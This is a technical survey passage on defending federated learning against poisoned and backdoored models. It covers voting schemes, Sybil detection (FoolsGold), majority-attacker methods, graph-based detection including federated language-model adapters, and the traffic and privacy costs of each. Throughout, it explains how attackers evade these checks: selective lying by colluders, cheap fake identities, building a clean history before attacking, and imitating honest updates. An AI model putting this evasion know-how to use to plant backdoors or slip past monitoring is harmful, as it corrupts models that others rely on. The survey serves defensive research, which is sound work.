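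A majority vote tolerates few honest mistakes when many voters are lying. If nine of 20 voters are malicious, two honest mistakes are enough to approve a poisoned model by 11 votes to 9. In *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022), the server therefore compares whole ballots. Each client runs all the models on its own data, looks for unusual changes in the output of every layer, and marks each model as good or bad. The server splits the ballots into two clusters, drops the smaller one and adopts the most common ballot in the larger one. In this example, if the liars approve many poisoned models, their ballots form the smaller cluster, and the nine correct ballots in the larger cluster outnumber the two mistaken ones.

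The clients do this testing in secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that keep the models secret even from the machine's owner. The enclaves don't guarantee honest votes, because a malicious client can feed its enclave false data.

In almost all of its tests, CrowdGuard caught every poisoned model and flagged no honest ones, even when 49 of 100 clients were malicious. Under the same kind of adaptive attack, a backdoor worked 80% of the time against BAFFLE, which had caught most adaptive attacks in its own tests.

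Comparing whole ballots can also backfire. Suppose only one of the nine colluders sends a poisoned model:

- Eight honest clients reject that model and nothing else.
- Three honest clients with unusual data reject it along with five good models.
- The nine colluders reject nothing.

The colluders' ballot differs from the correct one in a single entry, so the server clusters the colluders with the clients who voted correctly and drops the three unusual clients. The nine false ballots then beat the eight correct ones, although a simple majority would have rejected the poisoned model by 11 to 9. This can happen only if honest clients make several mistakes, which Rieger and colleagues found to be rare.

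Tests of voting schemes have mostly used simple lies, such as rating poisoned updates above honest ones, giving accomplices perfect scores or voting at random. *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (2021), which introduced VBFL, chose its voting threshold from a run in which malicious devices didn't lie when serving as validators. None of these tests included colluders who judge most updates fairly and lie about only a chosen few, a strategy that would be harder to notice.

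### One attacker with many identities

The calculations so far assume that each participant has one vote. An attacker that can register unlimited identities can choose the share of malicious clients. With 20 identities among 100 clients, it rarely captures a panel of ten. If it registers another 100, it holds 120 of 200 identities and captures more than 60% of panels.

Sybil identities also give an attacker more influence over the average, and the attacker may need only a few. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) describes a model trained on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit. The attacker's identities held images of the digit 1 labelled as 7. With one of these identities, the model misclassified 36% of 1s as 7s, and with two, 96%. Honest clients still outnumbered the attacker's two identities five to one, but only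 one honest client had correctly labelled 1s.

BlockFLow admits only accounts approved in advance, which works for hospitals but is difficult for an open network. Fung and colleagues assume that the attacker can get past such checks, and instead use the updates to detect the attacker's identities.

### How FoolsGold finds Sybil identities

Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that identities working towards the same goal send more similar updates than honest clients do. Random variation can hide this in a single round, so the server adds up all of each client's updates so far and compares the totals:

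$$s_{ij} = \cos\left(\sum_t \Delta_{i,t},\ \sum_t \Delta_{j,t}\right)$$

Restricting the comparison to the parameters that most affect the model's output stops attackers from looking different by changing parameters that don't matter.

Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client. An honest client may resemble the Sybils if it holds the class they are attacking. FoolsGold therefore includes a "pardoning" step. If $v_j > v_i$, the server multiplies $s_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$ when it judges client $i$. The client's weight is then one minus its highest remaining similarity. The server divides all weights by the largest one and applies

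$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \ln\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\right) + 0.5$$

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. In effect, a client whose rescaled weight is below 0.38 loses all influence, and one above 0.62 keeps all of it.

Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client with the targeted class has a similarity of 0.6 to both. Two children's hospitals have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. One general hospital has a similarity of 0.2 to the client with the targeted class, and every other similarity is at most 0.2.

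| Client | Weight without pardoning | Weight with pardoning |
|---|---|---|
| Each Sybil | 0 | 0 |
| Honest client with the targeted class | 0.5 | 1 |
| General hospital | 1 | 1 |
| Each children's hospital | 0 | 0 |

Pardoning protects the client with the targeted class, but not the children's hospitals. They are equally similar to each other, so the ratio $v_i/v_j$ is 1 and leaves their similarity scores unchanged. FoolsGold therefore poses the greatest risk to honest clients whose updates closely resemble another client's.

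In Rieger and colleagues' tests with 11 honest and nine malicious clients, FoolsGold removed every malicious model but kept only 9% of the honest ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

Fung and colleagues' own results were much better. On MNIST, FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 Sybils when there were ten honest clients. With five Sybils, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on MNIST and a face dataset, however similar the clients' data were. In most of these tests, FoolsGold compared updates from only the current round. Including updates from earlier rounds helped in a separate test with especially noisy updates.

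FoolsGold does worst against a lone attacker, because the attacker has no accomplice sending similar updates. In one such test on network traffic data, it penalised an honest client as if that client were colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum to catch lone attackers. The combination stopped a lone attacker and five Sybils attacking at the same time, which neither defence could do alone. However, the researchers had configured Multi-Krum in advance for exactly one attacker.

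An attacker that knows about FoolsGold can keep its identities' accumulated updates from becoming too similar by sending harmful updates only occasionally. This makes each identity less effective. In one setting, the attacker needed at least ten identities for every honest client holding the targeted class, whereas without the defence it only had to outnumber those clients. Needing more identities is much less of an obstacle if they are free. Rieger and colleagues add that an attacker can behave well for several rounds to build a favourable history before it attacks.

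FoolsGold requires the server to see individual updates, so it doesn't work with secure aggregation. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) presents SybilWall, which extends FoolsGold's idea to networks without a server.

### When attackers are the majority

FoolsGold can cope with a malicious majority only if its members resemble each other. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, drop this assumption but settle for a weaker result. The server keeps a list of $q$ models and tries to ensure that at least one of them is sound. Each round has four steps:

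1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random.
2. The client trains the model, and the server adds the result to the list, which now has $q+1$ models.
3. Every client votes for one model. Honest clients choose the one with the lowest loss on their own data.
4. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

Suppose only 20% of clients are honest and the list has five models. After training there are six candidates, so the least popular one has at most a sixth of the votes, or 16.7%. If all honest clients vote for the same model, it has at least 20% and stays on the list, whatever the others do. In general, the list needs at least $\lfloor 1/\gamma \rfloor$ models, where $\gamma$ is the honest share. Choosing the list size requires a lower bound on $\gamma$, which is hard to establish when an attacker can keep adding identities.

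Progress is slow because a round is certain to help only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client, which happens in $0.2/5 = 4\%$ of rounds in this example.

Honest clients may also disagree about which model is best. The proof assumes that they all have similarly distributed data and that each estimates a model's loss accurately with probability $p$. It requires $\gamma p^{q+1} > 1/(q+1)$, so in this example $p$ must be above 97%. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - \delta T$ after $T$ rounds, where $\delta$ is the chance of a failed vote in one round. If $\delta = 0.001$, this lower bound is 90% after 100 rounds and zero after 1,000.

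The stated minimum number of clients also appears too low, because one step of the published proof drops a square. With 40% honest clients, two models, $p = 0.98$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the stated formula requires about 80 clients, but restoring the square raises this to about 740.

The experiments used 35 clients with similarly distributed data, and between 40% and 80% of them were malicious. With 60% malicious clients, the best model on LiD-FL's list reached at least 71% accuracy on FEMNIST under each of six attacks. Each of the four other methods, including the median, fell to 1% or less under at least one attack. Against random noise, limiting the size of updates reached 78%, compared with 71% for LiD-FL.

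In these tests, malicious clients voted for the worst model on the list. Liu and colleagues also had them vote at random for any model except the best. Random voting usually did less harm, but under the "a little is enough" attack it reduced accuracy from 72% to 60%.

These figures are for the best model on the list. The server doesn't know which one is best, so each client has to choose by testing the models on its own data. This testing should reveal a model that performs badly, but not a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact. LiD-FL also doesn't identify attackers, so they can stay throughout training.

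### Attackers who imitate honest clients

Similarity between updates is also the main evidence in most client graphs. Attackers who model the relations between honest updates have evaded existing defences, according to *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (2025).

One reply is that attackers who hide well tend to do less damage. In the FedGraph experiments, Chen, Xu and colleagues varied how much of the attackers' data was poisoned. With more poison, the backdoors' average success rate under plain averaging rose from 38% to 75%, but FedGraph also caught more of the attackers. This supports the trade-off for attackers who only change the amount of poison, but doesn't test attackers who deliberately imitate honest clients.

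Another defence is to make the test unpredictable. Fung and colleagues suggest comparing random parts of the updates, so that attackers don't know what to disguise. For networks without a server, Pan and Tang (2026) argue in *Beyond Passive Aggregation* that attackers can learn to satisfy any fixed measure of distance or direction. In their method, some nodes therefore test their neighbours' models with secret random inputs. An honest model should have low confidence in its predictions on random noise, while a backdoored one may choose the attacker's target class with high confidence. Two further tests check whether small disturbances inside the model change its predictions and whether a few neurons react unusually strongly.

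Each auditing node can check only some of its neighbours per round. It favours those it trusts but regularly returns to those it has neglected, which gives wrongly suspected nodes a chance to recover. For each test, it divides the neighbour's distance from the median result by the typical distance. It adds these values for the three tests to get a total $Z$, and updates its trust in neighbour $j$:

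$$Q_j \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j + \alpha\, e^{-Z_j}$$

Because the typical distance is a median, at least half of the audited neighbours are at or beyond it on any one test. For each of them, the term $e^{-Z_j}$ in the formula is at most $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, even if everyone is honest. The cut-off for trust has to allow for this, or the node will exclude many honest neighbours. The median also offers no protection if most of the audited neighbours are colluding.

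Pan and Tang place the auditing nodes at well-connected points in the network to save work, and the other nodes give most of their weight to these auditors' models. They report that the method is competitive with leading defences against adaptive backdoors. They also say that secret inputs make targeted evasion practically impossible. This seems too strong, because an attacker who doesn't know the exact inputs may still know what kind of behaviour passes the tests, and Pan and Tang added the second test because attackers might learn to pass the first.

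## What do voting and graph analysis cost?

The main drawbacks of voting on individual updates are more traffic and less privacy, because reviewers need copies of other clients' updates. A client graph needs no extra traffic, but the server has to compare every pair of clients.

### Traffic

In FedReview, the server sends every update to every reviewer. If $U$ clients train, $R$ clients review and each update has size $M$, the extra traffic per round is

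$$U \times R \times M$$

Zheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. At 32 bits per parameter, an update is about 45 MB. Sending ten trainers' updates to ten reviewers therefore adds 4.5 GB per round. Ordinary training needs 0.9 GB, since each trainer downloads one model and uploads one update. Reviewers also need the current model, which adds another 0.45 GB unless the server sends them complete models instead of updates.

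Ordinary traffic is $2UM$, so the extra traffic is $R/2$ times that amount, whatever the size of the model. The extra traffic is five times the ordinary amount with ten reviewers, and 15 times with the 30 reviewers used on FEMNIST. Zheng and colleagues give no traffic figures.

Increasing the panel from 10 to 50 reviewers makes it much rarer for colluders to control it, but raises the extra traffic to 22.5 GB. *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (2025), a study of aircraft engines, includes a variant that sends each model to a single random client, because testing every model at every client took too long. This adds only half the ordinary traffic, but lets one dishonest client decide a model's score.

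Traffic grows fastest when every client reviews every other client, as in FIDELIS. With 150 clients and ResNet-18, each round transfers about 1,000 GB. *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) describes the same quadratic growth in networks where all clients exchange updates directly, compared with linear growth when they use a server. Carney and colleagues suggest letting smaller groups of clients do the checking in future versions.

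BAFFLE's validators receive only merged models, but they need about 20 past ones for comparison. Andreina and colleagues put this at 200 MB per validator, because their models take up about 10 MB each. Models of 45 MB would require 900 MB per validator, or 9 GB for a panel of ten. They say compression could reduce the traffic tenfold, but describe no test with compressed models. Compression might affect the vote, which depends on small changes in error rates.

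A validator that keeps local copies needs to download only the models it has missed. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, a validator has missed about nine of the last 20 models on average, which reduces the panel's traffic to about 4 GB. With 3,550 clients, the average is more than 19, so local copies hardly help. In a consortium whose members all train and validate in every round, the extra traffic is close to zero, because each member already downloads the newest model for training. If their test data stay the same, members can store just the old models' error rates instead of the models themselves.

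For language models, clients often train only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added parameters. The adapter that Chen, Xu and colleagues used in FedGraph has 16.8 million parameters, or 34 MB at 16 bits each. The full model, LLaMA2-7B, takes up about 13.5 GB. The table shows the traffic per round with ten trainers:

| What clients send | Ordinary training | Extra for ten reviewers | Extra for ten BAFFLE validators without copies |
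|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (45 MB) | 0.9 GB | 4.5 GB | 9 GB |
| Adapter (34 MB) | 0.7 GB | 3.4 GB | 6.7 GB |
| Full language model (13.5 GB) | 270 GB | 1,350 GB | 2,700 GB |

With adapters, voting on a language model takes about as much network traffic as voting on ResNet-18, but reviewers still need hardware that can run the full model.

### Computing and waiting

A FedReview reviewer runs each updated model once on its own data. As a rule of thumb, training on an example takes about three times as much computing as testing on it. FedReview's trainers go through their data five times, which takes as much computing as about 15 test runs. A reviewer checking ten updates does ten test runs. If all clients have equally large datasets, the panel of reviewers increases the clients' total computing by about two-thirds. With 30 updates to check, a reviewer does twice as much computing as a trainer.

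FIDELIS requires more computing per update, because clients calculate gradients instead of only running the model. With 150 clients, each one does this about 150 times per round. Carney and colleagues measured how long it took to create the judge models, but not how long the voting took. Between 25 and 200 clients, the creation time grew in proportion to the number of clients, and most of it went into training image classifiers. Zheng and colleagues report no running times.

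Voting also delays the next round, because reviewers can't start until the trainers have finished. At 100 megabits per second, a reviewer needs 36 seconds to download ten ResNet-18 updates and three hours for ten full language models. Andreina and colleagues save one exchange of messages by having the same clients validate and train. Each selected client checks the latest model and, if it finds no problem, starts training at once. If the other validators reject the model, that training is presumably wasted.

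Simpler checks save time. Validation in PoCQ doesn't involve running any models, and Abed and colleagues report that it takes half as long as in the fastest rival method and 92% less time than in VBFL. *Covenant-72B* describes how Gauntlet's validator limits the computation in its loss tests by using small batches of data.

Committees that must agree through a blockchain add further delay. *FWeb3* (2026) compared a single aggregator with committees of 5, 15 and 25 members, for 10 to 100 trainers. Rounds with a committee consistently took longer, although the extra time grew more slowly than the number of participants.

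*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) estimates the costs for 10,000 contributors and a committee of seven. A round would cost about $2 to $5 and take 15 minutes, most of which the committee would spend on merging and safety tests. The estimate allows 20 GB for the contributors' adapters, or 2 MB each, although the merged adapter is 80 MB. Unless contributors compress their adapters 40-fold, the committee would have to handle 800 GB.

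### The server's work on a client graph

To build a similarity graph of $N$ clients, the server compares $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of updates, each with $d$ parameters. For 100 clients with the FedGraph adapter, this takes about 83 billion multiplications. The work of message passing grows with the number of edges. If 32 numbers pass in each direction along each of the 4,950 edges, one layer needs only about 300,000 additions. The graph neural network therefore needs far less computation than building the graph from full updates.

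Chen, Xu and colleagues measured the cost of FedGraph with 50 clients. Merging the updates took 0.75 seconds, compared with 0.11 seconds for the plain average, and the whole round took 20% longer. But the clients trained for only two steps of five examples each. The percentage would shrink with longer training, contrary to the paper's claim that it would stay similar, because the graph takes the same time to build however long the clients train. In the main experiments, clients trained for up to 15 steps of 16 examples each. Training for the full 15 steps should take about 24 times as long, which would bring the extra time below 1%.

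The paper also estimates an overhead of 2% to 3% for 50 clients and 30% to 40% for 1,000 clients with much larger updates. The first figure is far below the measured 20%, so these estimates are not very reliable. If the measured extra time grows in proportion to the number of client pairs, it would reach about four minutes per round with 1,000 clients and seven hours with 10,000, using the same adapter. Better hardware would shorten these times, but they would still grow quadratically with the number of clients.

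The server can save most of this work by compressing the updates first. *Personalized Subgraph Federated Learning with Sheaf Collaboration* (2025) applies a graph method to compact summaries of clients, though to personalise their models rather than to find attackers. The server's training time was 0.3% longer with 50 clients than with 20, and 4.4% longer with 100 than with 20.

However, compressing the updates may remove signs of an attack. When Chen, Xu and colleagues compressed updates with a standard linear method and clustered the results, backdoors still worked 25% to 78% of the time. This test didn't use a graph, so it is only indirect evidence.

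Li, Cai and colleagues describe the overhead of HMP-GAE as low, but they tested it with seven clients and give no running times. According to their formula, the overhead of message passing grows linearly with the number of clients if the groups stay the same size, while the overhead of searching for similar clients and reconstructing the graph grows quadratically.

The size of the input may matter more. An adapter stores each weight change as two small matrices, and in the published method the server multiplies them to recover the full change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank-32 adapter, this turns about 262,000 numbers into 16.8 million. The description of the experiments implies that the server used the small matrices directly, which would avoid this increase.

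### What can reviewers learn from an update?

Reviewers who receive individual updates may be able to infer something about the senders' data. In FedReview, if 20 of 100 clients are malicious and ten clients review each round, about 90% of rounds have at least one malicious reviewer, who receives all ten of that round's updates. An honest client that trains in ten rounds reveals at least one update to about two-thirds of the other clients. In FIDELIS, clients publish their updates for all the other clients to read.

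An attacker can try to reconstruct training data by searching for inputs that would have produced the same update. This usually works best when the update comes from a single training step on a few examples, and worse after several passes over a large dataset. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) used Google's online notebook service to run privacy attacks on federated fine-tuning. The attacks were the most resource-intensive part of the federated experiments but needed less than 600 MiB of graphics memory, so most reviewers would have the hardware to try them. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Carney and colleagues measured how much a reviewer could recover, so the privacy loss from their schemes is unknown.

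A dishonest server can also alter the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. Reviewers can't do this, because they don't choose the model. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tests ways for clients to notice such attacks. One check, which analyses the loss, took 1.4 to 13.8 seconds depending on the model.

Schemes that share individual updates can try to protect them in several ways, each with its own cost:

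- **Noise:** Random noise can hide a client's data, but it can also ruin the model. Chen, Xu and colleagues tested noise as a defence against backdoors. A standard amount stopped all five backdoors but made the language model produce gibberish. A milder, adaptive version left the backdoors working 47% to 87% of the time. Noise also makes it harder for reviewers to tell good updates from bad ones.
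- **Encryption and secret sharing:** Clients can split their updates among several machines, as in SLVR. In the simplest version, each share is as large as the update, so three machines triple the upload. Li, Cai and colleagues list several recent defences that divide the work between two or three servers, including one that shrinks the updates first to speed up the private calculations.
- **Trusted hardware:** Secure enclaves like those in CrowdGuard require suitable processors and don't reduce traffic, because each enclave still needs all the models.

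### Cheaper defences

The median and the trimmed mean need no extra traffic, and the server only has to sort the clients' values for each parameter. Krum needs more computation because it measures the distance between every pair of updates, much as building a client graph does.

These rules can also lower accuracy. On Purchase-100, with a fairly mild scaling attack ($\lambda = 3$), Zheng and colleagues measured 62% accuracy with the plain average, 49% with the median and 26% with Multi-Krum. The trimmed mean reached 63% and FedReview 84%.

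A server with a small trusted dataset can test the models itself instead of relying on reviewers. In *VARS-FL* (2026), the server tests each returned model once on validation data it holds. With ten trainers, this takes ten tests per round, compared with 100 in FedReview, and adds no traffic. However, the validation data had the same mix of classes as the test data, which a real server may not be able to arrange.

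FLTrust, which also relies on clean data at the server, adds little running time too. In *Federated Art Chase*, 50 rounds took 12.0 to 12.7 seconds with FLTrust and 11.2 to 12.1 seconds with the plain average, a difference of roughly 6%. These times are short because the researchers had processed the images in advance.

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) presents FedMAST, in which the server looks for signs of backdoors in the updates. FedMAST increased the running time by 9%, or about 2.7 seconds per round, and required no extra work from clients. The backdoor worked about 1% of the time when one or two of the ten clients in each round were attackers, and 8% of the time when five were.

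Clients can also help without seeing each other's updates. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server sends the merged model to more clients than it needs, and each returns its loss. Those with the highest losses train next. If the average loss has risen by more than a set factor since the previous round, the server goes back to the last approved model. Having 20 clients test the model to select ten would add only 0.45 GB of traffic per round for ResNet-18. But a single client could force the server to go back by reporting a huge loss, and a backdoor could still pass the loss check.

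Some server-side tests take a lot of computation. *FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) scores each client by its Shapley value, the average gain in accuracy from adding its model to groups of other clients. According to the paper, the number of steps needed to calculate this exactly grows with $N!$, the number of possible orders of clients. Testing each group once is enough to get the exact value, but 20 clients still form about a million groups.

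The server therefore samples some orders. In tests with 20 clients on MNIST, accuracy stayed close to that of a clean run even when half the clients reversed their weights. Otmani and colleagues give no running times and leave larger numbers of clients to future work.

It's unclear whether voting is worth the resources it uses when the server has trusted data. Zheng and colleagues left FLTrust out of their comparison because they assumed the server had no such data. In the BAFFLE experiments, the clients' vote wrongly rejected far fewer clean models than the server did with its own dataset. Some evidence also favours graph analysis, since HMP-GAE was more accurate than FLTrust, but only in a small test with one kind of attack. A server that can collect representative examples should try testing updates on them first, because this uses far fewer resources.

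### At what scale does it become impractical?

Voting on individual updates is practical for a few dozen organisations that exchange adapters or small models. It is poorly suited to phones, since reviewing ten ResNet-18 updates means downloading 450 MB. If each of 1,000 clients reviewed all the others, each would download about 45 GB per round, which takes an hour at 100 megabits per second. Fixed-size review panels keep each client's download from growing with the number of clients, but full language models remain too large for most connections.

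A graph of a single round includes only the clients selected in that round. A server that selects 100 of a million phones has to compare 4,950 pairs, which would take about three seconds at the speed measured for FedGraph. With thousands of clients per round, the server would have to compress the updates first.

A permanent graph of all one million phones would have 500 billion possible edges. The server could store only the edges it has observed, but there would be very few of them, because a given pair of phones would take part in the same round only about once in 100 million rounds.
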